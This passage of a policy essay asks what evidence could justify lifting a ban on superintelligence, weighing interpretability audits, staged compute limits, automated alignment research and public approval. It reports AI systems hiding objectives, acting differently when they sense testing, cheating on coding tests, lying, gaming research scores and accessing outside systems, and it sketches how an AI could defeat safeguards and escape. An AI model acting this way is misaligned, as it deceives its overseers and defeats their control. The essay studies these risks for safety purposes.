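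The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced that representation with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They then split the model's representations of concepts into a part that the lens captures and a remainder. The captured part made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, yet swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

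Across the whole model, these verbalizable representations never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in activations. When they were suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. A method could therefore capture 90 per cent of the variance and still miss most of the deliberate reasoning.

This is encouraging for auditors, since a complicated plot presumably needs complex reasoning. In a model trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In a model disposed to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". During safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", and removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour the model had otherwise concealed. This gives testers a way to address evaluation awareness directly. But Gurnee and colleagues call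 the lens imperfect. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and it might never show a bias that works without deliberate reasoning.

A better measure of completeness would be how much a model's outputs change when its activations are replaced with the explained part. In the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a 2025 post by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one reader goes further and suggests that if developers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another replies that no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20 to 50 per cent of the tiny parts of a model that it addressed. A further objection is that the explained part could still carry hidden information in the exact values of its activations.

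Running only the explained part is a good idea in principle and resembles Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to rewrite what a network has learned as ordinary code. As an exit criterion, it has a flaw that more research may not fix. The percentage explained is an average over the texts that researchers try, so a goal that affects one answer in a million barely changes it. Systems above the cap may also use concepts for which people have no words.

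### Predicting behaviour in new situations

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. Evaluators can check those predictions against the model's behavior without knowing the true explanation in advance.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Would this change your answer?* They looked for odd behaviour that had arisen naturally and edited the prompts to find its cause. The model Gemma-3-27B misread a short function for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. The function named its inputs "max" and "min" but did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

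Another AI system then received the original exchange and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. The predictor could consult one of three tools that read the model's activations: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) or natural-language autoencoders (which describe activations in ordinary prose). None of the tools improved its predictions, and the result was the same with predictors from three companies.

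The tools usually detected both the feature of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but not the link between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output described one as causing the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that made a difference. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that better tools might recover these links, or that activations alone may not contain them. They also barred the predictor from altering the model's internals, since that would have been close to running the experiment, so their result does not cover methods that alter internals.

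Predicting a model's behaviour with interpretability tools seems the fairest of the proposed tests because it uses behaviour that nobody planted. The rule should require predictions to be better with the tools than without them, since a clever predictor might do well from the text alone. Assessors can score only predictions they can safely check, which excludes what a superintelligence would do with a real chance to seize power. Success on ordinary behaviour would not prove that the tools work in that situation, though failure would leave little reason to trust them.

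### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues ran an influential blind audit in 2025. They trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting biases in its reward model, the system that grades answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four investigating teams found the objective. The teams used several techniques, including sparse autoencoders.

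Three successes out of four is promising, but with so small a sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 19 to 99 per cent. The result also concerns a single objective in a single model. Human teams are also hard to recruit, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as loyalty to Russia's interests or inventing citations. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses.

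The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without looking inside the model, by making it continue many varied pieces of raw text outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the model's internals helped with some models, but they produced slightly worse results on average than conversation alone with the models most robustly trained not to confess. In one group of models, the agent found a hidden opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 runs without sparse autoencoders and in eight with them. With two of the tools that worked only through prompts, it found this opposition in 15.

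The agent was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In several cases the tools surfaced relevant clues and the agent failed to draw the right conclusion, so a stronger auditor might make better use of the same evidence. But the benchmark is easier than a real audit in one important way, because every model in it has something to find. An assessor deciding whether to lift a ban needs to know how often auditors report an objective that isn't there, and what it means when they report nothing. A serious audit would therefore have to include clean models, without telling the auditors which ones they were.

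Newer tools that describe activations in prose are easier to use but hard to check. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the right description was identified in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. When the alternative was a fluent description containing one to four false claims, the true description was identified only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. An auditor could therefore know that a description belongs to the right activation but not whether a damning sentence in it is true. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims and improved results on auditing tasks, but found that prolonged training could make some of those results worse.

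### The dispute over detecting deception

Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His own forecast was less ambitious. He would "bet strongly" on a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), and he worried that powerful AI would arrive first. A ban would give researchers time to develop interpretability before that happens.

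Nanda replied that time may not be enough. He argues that auditors can find evidence of deception, but that showing a model contains none is extremely hard because they cannot know what they have missed. They would also have to decide whether understanding 90 per cent of the model is enough, or whether they need 99.99 per cent. He expects models to contain a long tail of messy special cases, and thinks a clever enough system might learn to make its computations unreadable to the tools. He used to believe that interpretability could provide reliable safeguards, but is now pessimistic that any method, including behavioural tests, can provide them against superintelligence.

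Nanda still works on interpretability. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), his team has given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now chooses tasks on which it can measure progress with today's systems. He points to Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simply adjusting activations worked better than more complex methods. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had come to favor probes, which are simple detectors for a particular concept, as one of several safeguards.

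The evidence since then supports Nanda's view on reliability, though Amodei's deadline has not passed. The Jacobian lens is the kind of advance Amodei hoped for, and Anthropic now uses interpretability to look for unspoken evaluation awareness in its models before release. But Karvonen and colleagues observe that in its published reports Anthropic mostly hedges about how far to trust these findings, because they cannot be confirmed any other way.

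Even if Anthropic meets its goal, detecting "most model problems" would be a poor exit criterion. A tool that found 95 per cent of problems would be very valuable to a company that can fix the rest after release, but the remaining 5 per cent might include the one that matters for superintelligence.

### When an audit finds every planted objective

Suppose that auditors become much better and find every objective anyone plants. They then examine a new system and find nothing. If q was the chance of a dangerous hidden objective before the audit, s is the share of such objectives that auditors detect, and they never raise false alarms, the chance that one remains is

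q(1 − s) / [q(1 − s) + (1 − q)]

If there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, an audit must detect about 99.6 per cent of such objectives for a clean result to lower that chance to 0.1 per cent. By the rule of three, auditors would have to find about 750 independent planted objectives in a row to establish that detection rate with 95 per cent confidence, and *AuditBench* has 14.

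Even 750 successes would measure s only for planted objectives. Researchers usually plant these through brief, narrow training, which leaves obvious traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations before and after such training and found traces of the objective even on the first few words of unrelated text (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*). An objective that arose gradually during ordinary training might leave no such traces, and auditors might have no earlier version of the model without the objective to use for comparison.

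*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the method of planting a quirk in a model affects whether the quirk is detected. The researchers used seven methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that each version showed its quirk about equally often. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41 per cent of the time on average, but only about 11 per cent of the time when it was mixed into a normal stage of the model's training, which is more realistic. The figure was about 5 per cent for models that had learned the quirk by imitating those more realistic ones.

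If auditors detected natural objectives only 11 per cent of the time, finding nothing would reduce the risk in the example from 20 per cent to about 18 per cent. The models were very small and their quirks trivial, so the figures do not carry over to advanced systems. But they show that the detection rate for quirks planted one way can be several times the rate for quirks planted another way, and nobody knows which kind a natural objective would resemble.

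Passing the audit would therefore show that the auditors are competent and that the system probably has no objective of the kinds they practised on. Planting objectives in many more ways would strengthen the evidence, as would a record of how well auditors catch failures that nobody planted. To build that record, auditors could file their findings before each permitted model's release, and an assessor could later check whether they had caught the problems that users discovered.

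Interpretability is not sufficient as an exit criterion, however mature it becomes. Developers might see exactly what is wrong with a system without knowing how to fix it, and an audit that finds no problems does not protect against misuse. It is harder to say whether interpretability is necessary. A proof or a well-tested theory of how training shapes goals could in principle serve the same purpose, and if Nanda is right, a ban that required mature interpretability might never end. It seems better to require some evidence about a system's goals that does not depend on how it behaves when it may detect that it is being observed. Interpretability is the most likely source of that evidence, and a clean audit should be given only as much weight as the auditors' measured detection rate supports.

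Even with today's tools, a positive finding deserves more weight than a negative one. If auditors see signs of a hidden objective and confirm it by provoking the behaviour it would produce, the ban should stay until someone has explained and removed the cause. Without that confirmation, governments that want the ban lifted could dismiss a word like "secretly" in an interpretability readout as noise.

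## Evidence from below the cap and lifting it in steps

While a human-level cap is in force, every alignment test, safety case and audit concerns a system at or below roughly human level. Lifting the cap would allow stronger systems, so an assessor has to judge how far the findings apply to them.

### Why success below the cap may not carry over

Yudkowsky and Soares make the best-known argument that such results may not carry over at all. It has five premises:

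1. Under the cap, people can test only systems that are too weak to take permanent control.
2. A stronger system will have options that those systems lacked, including seizing control and resisting correction.
3. The way a system behaves without an option does not by itself show what it would do with the option.
4. Any forecast of the stronger system's behaviour therefore depends on a theory of how AI systems change as they become more capable, and nobody has tested that theory above the cap.
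5. If the theory is wrong, the failure may be irreversible, leaving nobody to correct the theory and try again.

It follows that success below the cap does not establish that the same methods will work above it.

The claim that stronger systems have new options is close to true by definition, since the cap exists to stop people building systems with those options. The claim about behaviour without an option rests on simple probability. Suppose that, before testing, a system has a 70 per cent chance of being aligned, a 20 per cent chance of being openly misaligned, and a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned but behaving well until it can win. Perfect test results rule out open misalignment. The chance that the system is aligned rises to 87.5 per cent (70 ÷ 80), but the chance that it is misaligned and waiting also rises, from 10 to 12.5 per cent. More tests of the same kind will not change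 either figure, because both kinds of system pass them all.

The problem can arise even if the system is not plotting. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, points out that an AI's mind is liable to change a lot as it develops into a superintelligence. If the AI builds smarter successors, their internal workings will probably differ from those researchers studied.

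Theories sometimes fail outside the range in which people tested them. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites Newton's law of gravity, which was slightly wrong about Mercury's orbit. Astronomers looked for an unseen planet to explain the discrepancy before Einstein found the real reason. They were wrong for decades, but the mistake harmed nobody.

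By this argument, evidence from below the cap is insufficient, but it may still be useful. Researchers can use the smaller gaps between permitted models to test a theory of how AI systems change. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) suggests training a forecaster to predict which failures will appear in one generation of models from what people knew about the previous one. An assessor could score its predictions the same way as human experts' predictions, but every success would come from a setting where people could survive a mistake.

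### Small steps, and when a step is too large

The usual reply is that developers could go from human level to superintelligence in steps, building a slightly stronger system, studying it, and using what they learn to align the next one. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a version of this plan in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, although they doubt that it will work. People start with an Agent 0 that they have confirmed is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Agent 0 helps them estimate the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, they deploy Agent 1, which helps them assess Agent 2, and so on. The plan relies on each step being small enough for one agent to do the research needed to align its successor.

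Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks experience so far supports gradual progress. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he recalls that several models from late 2024 and early 2025 cheated on coding tests or lied, which worried him enough to write an internal memo. By November 2025, newer and more capable models were doing much better in automated audits, and simple additions to the training data had produced much of the improvement. But Leike describes this as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models do. He wrote this in January 2026, months before OpenAI's unreleased model accessed external systems during internal tests.

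The two sides also disagree about whether there is a sharp line to cross. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares implicitly assume one. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes a similar view that no new model will gain a decisive advantage, because models need so much capital, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far progressed very smoothly. A commenter on *A non-review* grants that gradual progress might bring a warning, since a system with a 10 per cent chance of taking over might try anyway, but adds that a system with a 95 per cent chance would still be in a new situation.

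The commenter seems right, because a smooth rise in ability can abruptly change what a system can do without being stopped. Suppose a system must defeat five independent safeguards to escape. If its chance of defeating each one is 50 per cent, it escapes 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). At 90 per cent, it escapes 59 per cent of the time.

In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares the most powerful system a developer has built with the "safety range", the level of capability the developer knows how to make safe. By this test, a step is too large if it takes the system beyond that range. Nobody can measure the range directly, but an assessor could look for signs that a proposed step would exceed it. For example, the new system might be able to defeat safeguards that hold the present one, or people might no longer understand its work well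 enough to tell good from bad. A step is also too large if the next one is due before serious failures have had time to appear. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when a system works for days, and they expect that researchers will need many long runs to observe them reliably.

Smaller steps do not automatically reduce the total risk, because there are more of them. Twenty steps with a 1 per cent chance of disaster each add up to an 18 per cent chance. If the steps are half the size, there are forty of them, and if each carries a 0.5 per cent risk, the total is still 18 per cent. If the risk of each step falls to 0.25 per cent, the total is about 10 per cent. The case for small steps therefore depends on people learning enough from each one to make the next much safer.

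### Raising a compute limit in stages

Finke envisages raising the limit on training computation in steps, each taken once a relaxation condition is met. The limit might go from 10²⁴ operations to 10²⁵ and then 10²⁶, and a high enough limit would amount to ending the agreement. He wants the conditions to address catastrophic misuse, catastrophic social disruption and AI systems that escape control.

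Before raising the limit to 10²⁵, an assessor could check whether developers had correctly predicted the failures of models trained at 10²⁴, whether auditors had found the problems that users later discovered, and whether controls on misuse had worked. Finke also suggests that each state could have to report on how it would handle the effects of advanced AI.

Another check is the number of incidents in which permitted AI systems cause harm. Finke regards frequent incidents as a sign that the limit should stay, but their absence as only weak evidence for raising it, because the systems that would follow would be more powerful. The incident count is also a better guide to misuse than to alignment. The AI Risk Repository attributed 211 of the 370 incidents it recorded in 2025 to malicious actors.

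A staged plan needs a rule for lowering the limit again. The parties to the MIRI draft could presumably lower its thresholds as well as raise them, but if that required a new agreement, the states that gained most from the higher limit could block it. An automatic reversal would be safer. If a model trained under the new limit escaped containment, sabotaged its developer's work or failed in a way that its safety case had ruled out, the old limit would return until someone had explained the failure and shown that the explanation was right.

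### How a compute limit loosens by itself

Any such schedule has to account for better algorithms. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, a run of 10²⁴ operations five years into the ban would match one of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ at its start. If the assessor then raised the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, the largest permitted run would use ten times as many operations but be equivalent to about 2,400 times the largest run permitted when the ban began.

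To keep the most capable permitted model at the same level, the parties would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. After five years, the limit would be about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the 10²² threshold under which the draft requires no approval or monitoring. By then, anyone could legally and privately train a model as capable as the largest one permitted at the start.

Small computers would become a problem too. The draft lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 chips would need about two years to train a model that takes 10²⁴ operations. After five years of improvements in algorithms, the same chips could train an equally capable model in three days.

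This is why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research. The parties could in principle adjust to a steady threefold gain each year, but some advances come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation required by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. An approach other than deep learning might need an amount of computation far below any limit. Under the draft, inspectors would therefore check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research.

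Restrictions will probably slow the drift but not stop it, since some researchers may break the rules and permitted work may turn out to have forbidden uses. An assessor should therefore define each step by what the models can do in tests as well as by the computation used to train them.

### A single monitored project

In the MIRI draft, only the international project would take the steps, while everyone else remained under the original limit. Finke thinks a single project could give safety research more time and money than competing companies can, because a company that slows down expects its rivals to overtake it. A single project would also make the limit easier to restore, since the parties would have to stop one developer instead of dozens.

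Scher and colleagues require only that the project proceed "with due caution". Finke points out that the project would still have to decide when to impose further restrictions and when to end them. The parties could decide more of this before the project starts. For each new system, staff would record predictions of its behaviour, an outside team would try to break its safeguards, and inspectors would confirm that it could not communicate with the outside world. If the system then did something dangerous that nobody had predicted, the project would go back to the previous system.

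Finke warns that a single project could become powerful compared with any one state. Its staff might also share a mistaken assumption that a rival laboratory would have questioned, so it would be worth funding a separate team to try different methods.

### Which steps people can undo

Restoring a limit on training does not remove the models that developers have already trained. Scher and colleagues note that once running a model is enough to cause a catastrophe, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models, and that this requires more invasive inspections. How much a government can undo depends on what the developer has done with the model.

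| Step | How to reverse it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Training a stronger model in a sealed facility | Delete the weights | What the researchers learned |
| Offering it through the developer's servers | Cut off access | The work that users have already done with it |
| Building larger data centres | Shut or dismantle them | The ability to rebuild them |
| Publishing a more efficient training method | Impossible | Stronger models for the same computation |
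| Releasing the model's weights | Impossible | Copies that anyone can run or alter |

Releasing the weights also undermines the safety case, because the developer no longer controls the system or how it is deployed. Leike writes that making an equally smart but malicious version of Claude "would be pretty easy". He presumably means for Anthropic's own staff, but anyone with the weights and some skill could attempt the same with a released model. Theft has the same effect as release, so the assessor should check a developer's security before permitting a stronger model, even if the developer plans to keep it private.

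The steps in the first two rows of the table can be undone only if the model has not escaped or copied itself. Subject to that condition, a staged plan should start with sealed facilities and leave publication and the release of weights until last, if it allows them at all.

### Using AI to do the alignment research

Human-level AI might supply the missing evidence. Leike argues that people don't have to align superintelligence directly if they can build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it. Experts could still read and check the model's work because it would be at human level. A human-level cap would permit such a model, but the lower cap in the MIRI draft is meant to rule it out.

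In August 2026 Chen and colleagues published a test of how well current AI does part of this work. Automated researchers run by Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten known failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and trying them on small open models. They could see their scores on several benchmarks but not the test questions, and a further benchmark was hidden from them entirely.

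The top-scoring method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then compared the automated researchers with 28 human researchers. The human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and they submitted ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the automated score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

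In another experiment, closer to what a staged plan would require, they had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the corrected model scored 65 per cent in an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is some evidence that a weaker AI can help align a stronger one, at least when the gap in capability is small.

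But the automated researchers need a score that they can try to improve. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the systems with nothing to work on when a failure is new or was too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a benchmark. Those are the failures that matter most when lifting a cap. A monitor also caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent), mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

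Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that has no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. One question was about how far people can control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resemble what a model was trained on. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the agents' results 2 and 1 out of six, both clear rejections.

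The agents did all the engineering, but their judgement was poor. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of reconsidering the research. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems when it repeated one of the tasks. Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew an AI had written what they were reading, and they might have preferred their own approach. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

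Both teams used Opus 4.8, so the contrast probably comes more from the tasks than from the model. The model does well when someone else has defined success and badly when it has to judge what would answer the question. An assessor has to make the same kind of judgment when deciding whether evidence from below the cap applies above it.

Better models might not remove this difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even an AI that isn't trying to sabotage the research could produce a convincing but mistaken safety assessment. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that survive tend to be ones reviewers miss. The results may also share assumptions, which would make their errors more likely to coincide. Suppose ten papers find a new model safe, and each has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is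 about six in a million. But if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and all are wrong if it is, the chance is at least 5 per cent.

Scher and colleagues have two main objections to relying on automated alignment research. The first is that early human-level systems may be unable to solve alignment quickly, while more capable ones would have a better chance but would be more dangerous to build. The second is that developers would need either to align the early systems or to get useful work from misaligned ones. Scher and colleagues think each seems unlikely and would be hard to confirm. They grant that the approach might work with a detailed plan and far more caution than the field shows today, but call it "an irresponsible gamble".

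Their first objection is less persuasive for work that people can check. *A non-review* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for treating AI as either too weak to help much or too dangerous to trust, and the results of Chen and colleagues suggest that some useful systems fall between the two. An assessor could accept an AI-written proof that a simple program can check, or a training method that works on a hidden benchmark. But assessors should give little weight to an AI's overall judgement that the next system is safe until people can test such judgements without relying on the AI that made them.

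In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith urges people to try extremely hard to make automated alignment research work, despite the many ways it could fail. He fears that AI will speed up the development of more capable systems while safety research still depends on slow, scarce humans. A working ban weakens that reason for haste. It lets people check AI-produced research at their own pace, though they would wait longer for whatever superintelligence might offer.

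## Democratic approval as a criterion

The Statement on Superintelligence would keep the ban in place until there was "strong public buy-in", even if scientists agreed that a particular superintelligence would be safe and the assessor accepted their evidence. Public approval wouldn't make the system safer. The case for requiring it is that people may refuse a risk even when experts call it small, and that safety is only part of what they have to decide.

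### Consent and values

The argument from consent is that building superintelligence requires permission from the people it would put at risk, just as a surgeon who is sure that an operation is safe still needs the patient's permission. Building it would expose everyone to some risk of death, including people who would gain little and could not opt out. Imposing a serious risk on people without their consent wrongs them, even if the harm never happens. Expert estimates of the risk cannot replace this permission, because experts cannot accept a risk on anyone else's behalf.

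Strictly requiring every affected person's consent would forbid almost everything. Drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking them, and eight billion people will never unanimously accept anything. The usual reply is that collective approval can stand in for individual consent. Pedestrians can vote for lower speed limits, and most of them also benefit from cars. But people who vote against superintelligence and lose will face the same risk as those who voted for it. That is a reason to require more than a bare majority and to share the benefits with the losing side.

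The argument from values applies even if the risk is zero. A safe superintelligence could still take over most important decisions or make its owner enormously powerful. In Bryson Gillette's survey of American adults, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 65 per cent called the replacement of human decision-making a good reason not to build superhuman AI. 58 per cent considered ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to build it and 22 per cent considered it a bad one, a disagreement that alignment research cannot settle.

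Voters can decide whether a risk is acceptable without estimating it themselves. Most cannot judge whether an alignment method works, and in the same survey, just under half correctly judged whether AI can already deceive people. But if experts put the chance of extinction at 0.1 per cent, voters can decide whether curing diseases sooner is worth that risk. Patients make similar decisions about surgery without being able to check the surgeon's statistics.

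This division of labour breaks down when voters reject the experts' figure, for example by voting no because they believe the true risk is 10 per cent. Rejecting the figure is sometimes reasonable, because it depends partly on whether developers will keep their promises, and alignment researchers have no special skill at judging that. Ignorance doesn't explain most of the opposition either. Among the people who knew most about what AI can do, 72 per cent thought superhuman AI should wait for proof of safety or never be built, compared with 49 per cent of those who knew least.

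### What Americans say about the conditions

FLI published this survey with the Statement in October 2025. Bryson Gillette, a polling firm, questioned 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", along with brief summaries of the arguments for and against it.

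The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 per cent of respondents wanted superhuman AI developed either never or only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. Only 5 per cent wanted it developed "as quickly as possible". About 11 per cent preferred to leave its development to normal business processes, and Bryson Gillette classed another 16 per cent as ambiguous.

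Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the 64 per cent into 30 per cent who never want superhuman AI and 34 per cent who want to wait until it is safe. In FLI's announcement, Hardin describes all of them as people who want to wait for scientific agreement. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, says in the same announcement that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5 per cent from 100, which counts the undecided and the supporters of ordinary commercial development as opponents of a race.

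The split shows that strong approval might be hard to win. If experts confirmed that superhuman AI is safe and everyone stuck to their answer, the 34 per cent who were waiting would join the 16 per cent who already favoured development, making 50 per cent. If everyone who was ambiguous or unsure joined them too, approval would reach 70 per cent.

Later pollsters asked likely voters more directly about the conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) came closest to the Statement, asking 1,004 people in February 2026 how much they agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it "can be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. "Can be done" is easier to meet than the Statement's "will be done". In June, AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) asked 1,007 people about several versions of the choice.

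| Poll | Choice offered | For waiting or a ban | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, February | Prohibit superintelligence until there is consensus and public support: agree or disagree | 69% | 9% | 24% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | No AI smarter than humans until companies can demonstrate control: agree or disagree | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
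| AI Policy Institute, June | Temporary ban or mandatory guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |

The last two rows describe the same ban, which would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research had proved them safe. Support fell by 42 points when the alternative changed from no regulation to guardrails, which included measures to stop AI from evading human control. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the higher figure as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition.

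At least 48 per cent of the June sample must have both agreed that companies should wait until they can demonstrate control and preferred guardrails to the ban (82 + 66 − 100). These answers are compatible, since a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than people. Many respondents may also have assumed that guardrails would work. The statement about control came with no counterargument, which tends to raise agreement.

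Offering a conditional option also reduces support for a permanent ban. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports an earlier survey in which 63 per cent agreed that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. That is about twice the share who chose "never" in Bryson Gillette's survey, which also offered the option of waiting for safety. The surveys used different samples, but the gap is large enough that whoever words the question could decide whether the public appears to approve.

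### Polls, votes and assemblies

An opinion poll measures the answers people give after a few minutes' thought, when nothing depends on their answers. A law could make polls binding by fixing the question, the sampling method and the required level of support in advance, for example 60 per cent in three polls a year apart. But respondents might answer differently if they knew their answers could lift the ban.

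A legislative vote is the easiest form of democratic approval to make binding, because normally only the legislature can repeal a statutory ban. It measures support among representatives, who may trade their votes on AI for votes on other issues. Voters choose those representatives based on many issues, so a legislature can approve superintelligence while most of the public opposes it.

A referendum avoids that problem by putting one question to everyone who turns out. A ban could require a referendum before it can be lifted, although the United States has never held a national referendum and would need a new procedure. The result measures opinion after a campaign, so it partly reflects which side had more money to spend.

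A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected group, chosen to reflect the wider population, that studies an issue and makes recommendations. It shows what a cross-section of the public thinks after learning about the subject. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a proposal for a permanent assembly in Britain. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, French-speaking Switzerland held an assembly in November 2025 on AI's place in society, supported by a survey of 734 residents. Its members met for four full days.

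An assembly is too small to measure public approval precisely. If 60 of 100 members vote yes, the share of the public that would vote yes after the same study could be from about 50 to 70 per cent. Assemblies usually only advise, but a law could require a referendum on their recommendations. Ireland held a referendum on its abortion ban in 2018 after a citizens' assembly recommended changing it, and two-thirds of voters supported repeal.

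An assembly could also act before anyone has a system for it to approve. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* suggests that assemblies set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and afterwards review whether institutions acted legitimately. An assembly could likewise set the highest risk at which a ban may end, before its members know which company or country would profit from meeting that limit.

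### Which public has to approve

All the polls above sampled Americans, who make up about 4 per cent of the people at risk. If the American and Chinese publics both approved, nearly four-fifths of humanity would still have no say. Approval would also be hard to measure in China, where people cannot campaign freely against government policy and may not answer pollsters candidly. The MIRI draft does not require public approval, and the executive council that could change its limits would at first represent only the United States and China.

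An American vote is a poor guide to what people in other countries would accept, because public opinion on AI differs between countries. In a nine-country survey, 50 per cent of Americans said that AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35 per cent of people in continental Europe, according to Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*.

Requiring every state to approve would respect the consent of each, but it would also give each a veto. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had a 99 per cent chance of approving and decided independently, the chance that all would approve would be only 14 per cent (0.99¹⁹³). A government could also withhold its approval until the others paid for it.

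The European Union uses a compromise for many of its decisions, which need the support of 55 per cent of member states representing 65 per cent of the population. Applied worldwide, this rule would prevent two great powers from lifting the ban by themselves and prevent one small state from blocking everyone else. India and China together have about 35 per cent of the world's population, so they could come close to blocking a decision to lift the ban on their own. Some people would still bear a risk that their government had voted against, and some governments would vote without consulting their publics.

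Pollsters could consult those publics directly. UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) covered 21 countries with 63 per cent of the world's population, in 36 languages. GZERO Media (2026) reports a survey by the research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, excluding China. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, runs online deliberations every two months with people from over 70 countries, according to Agnew, its research director. The organisation's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes one in which 1,041 people in 64 countries discussed how to share the wealth from AI. That is about 16 people per country, which is enough to collect views but too few to tell whether any one country approves.

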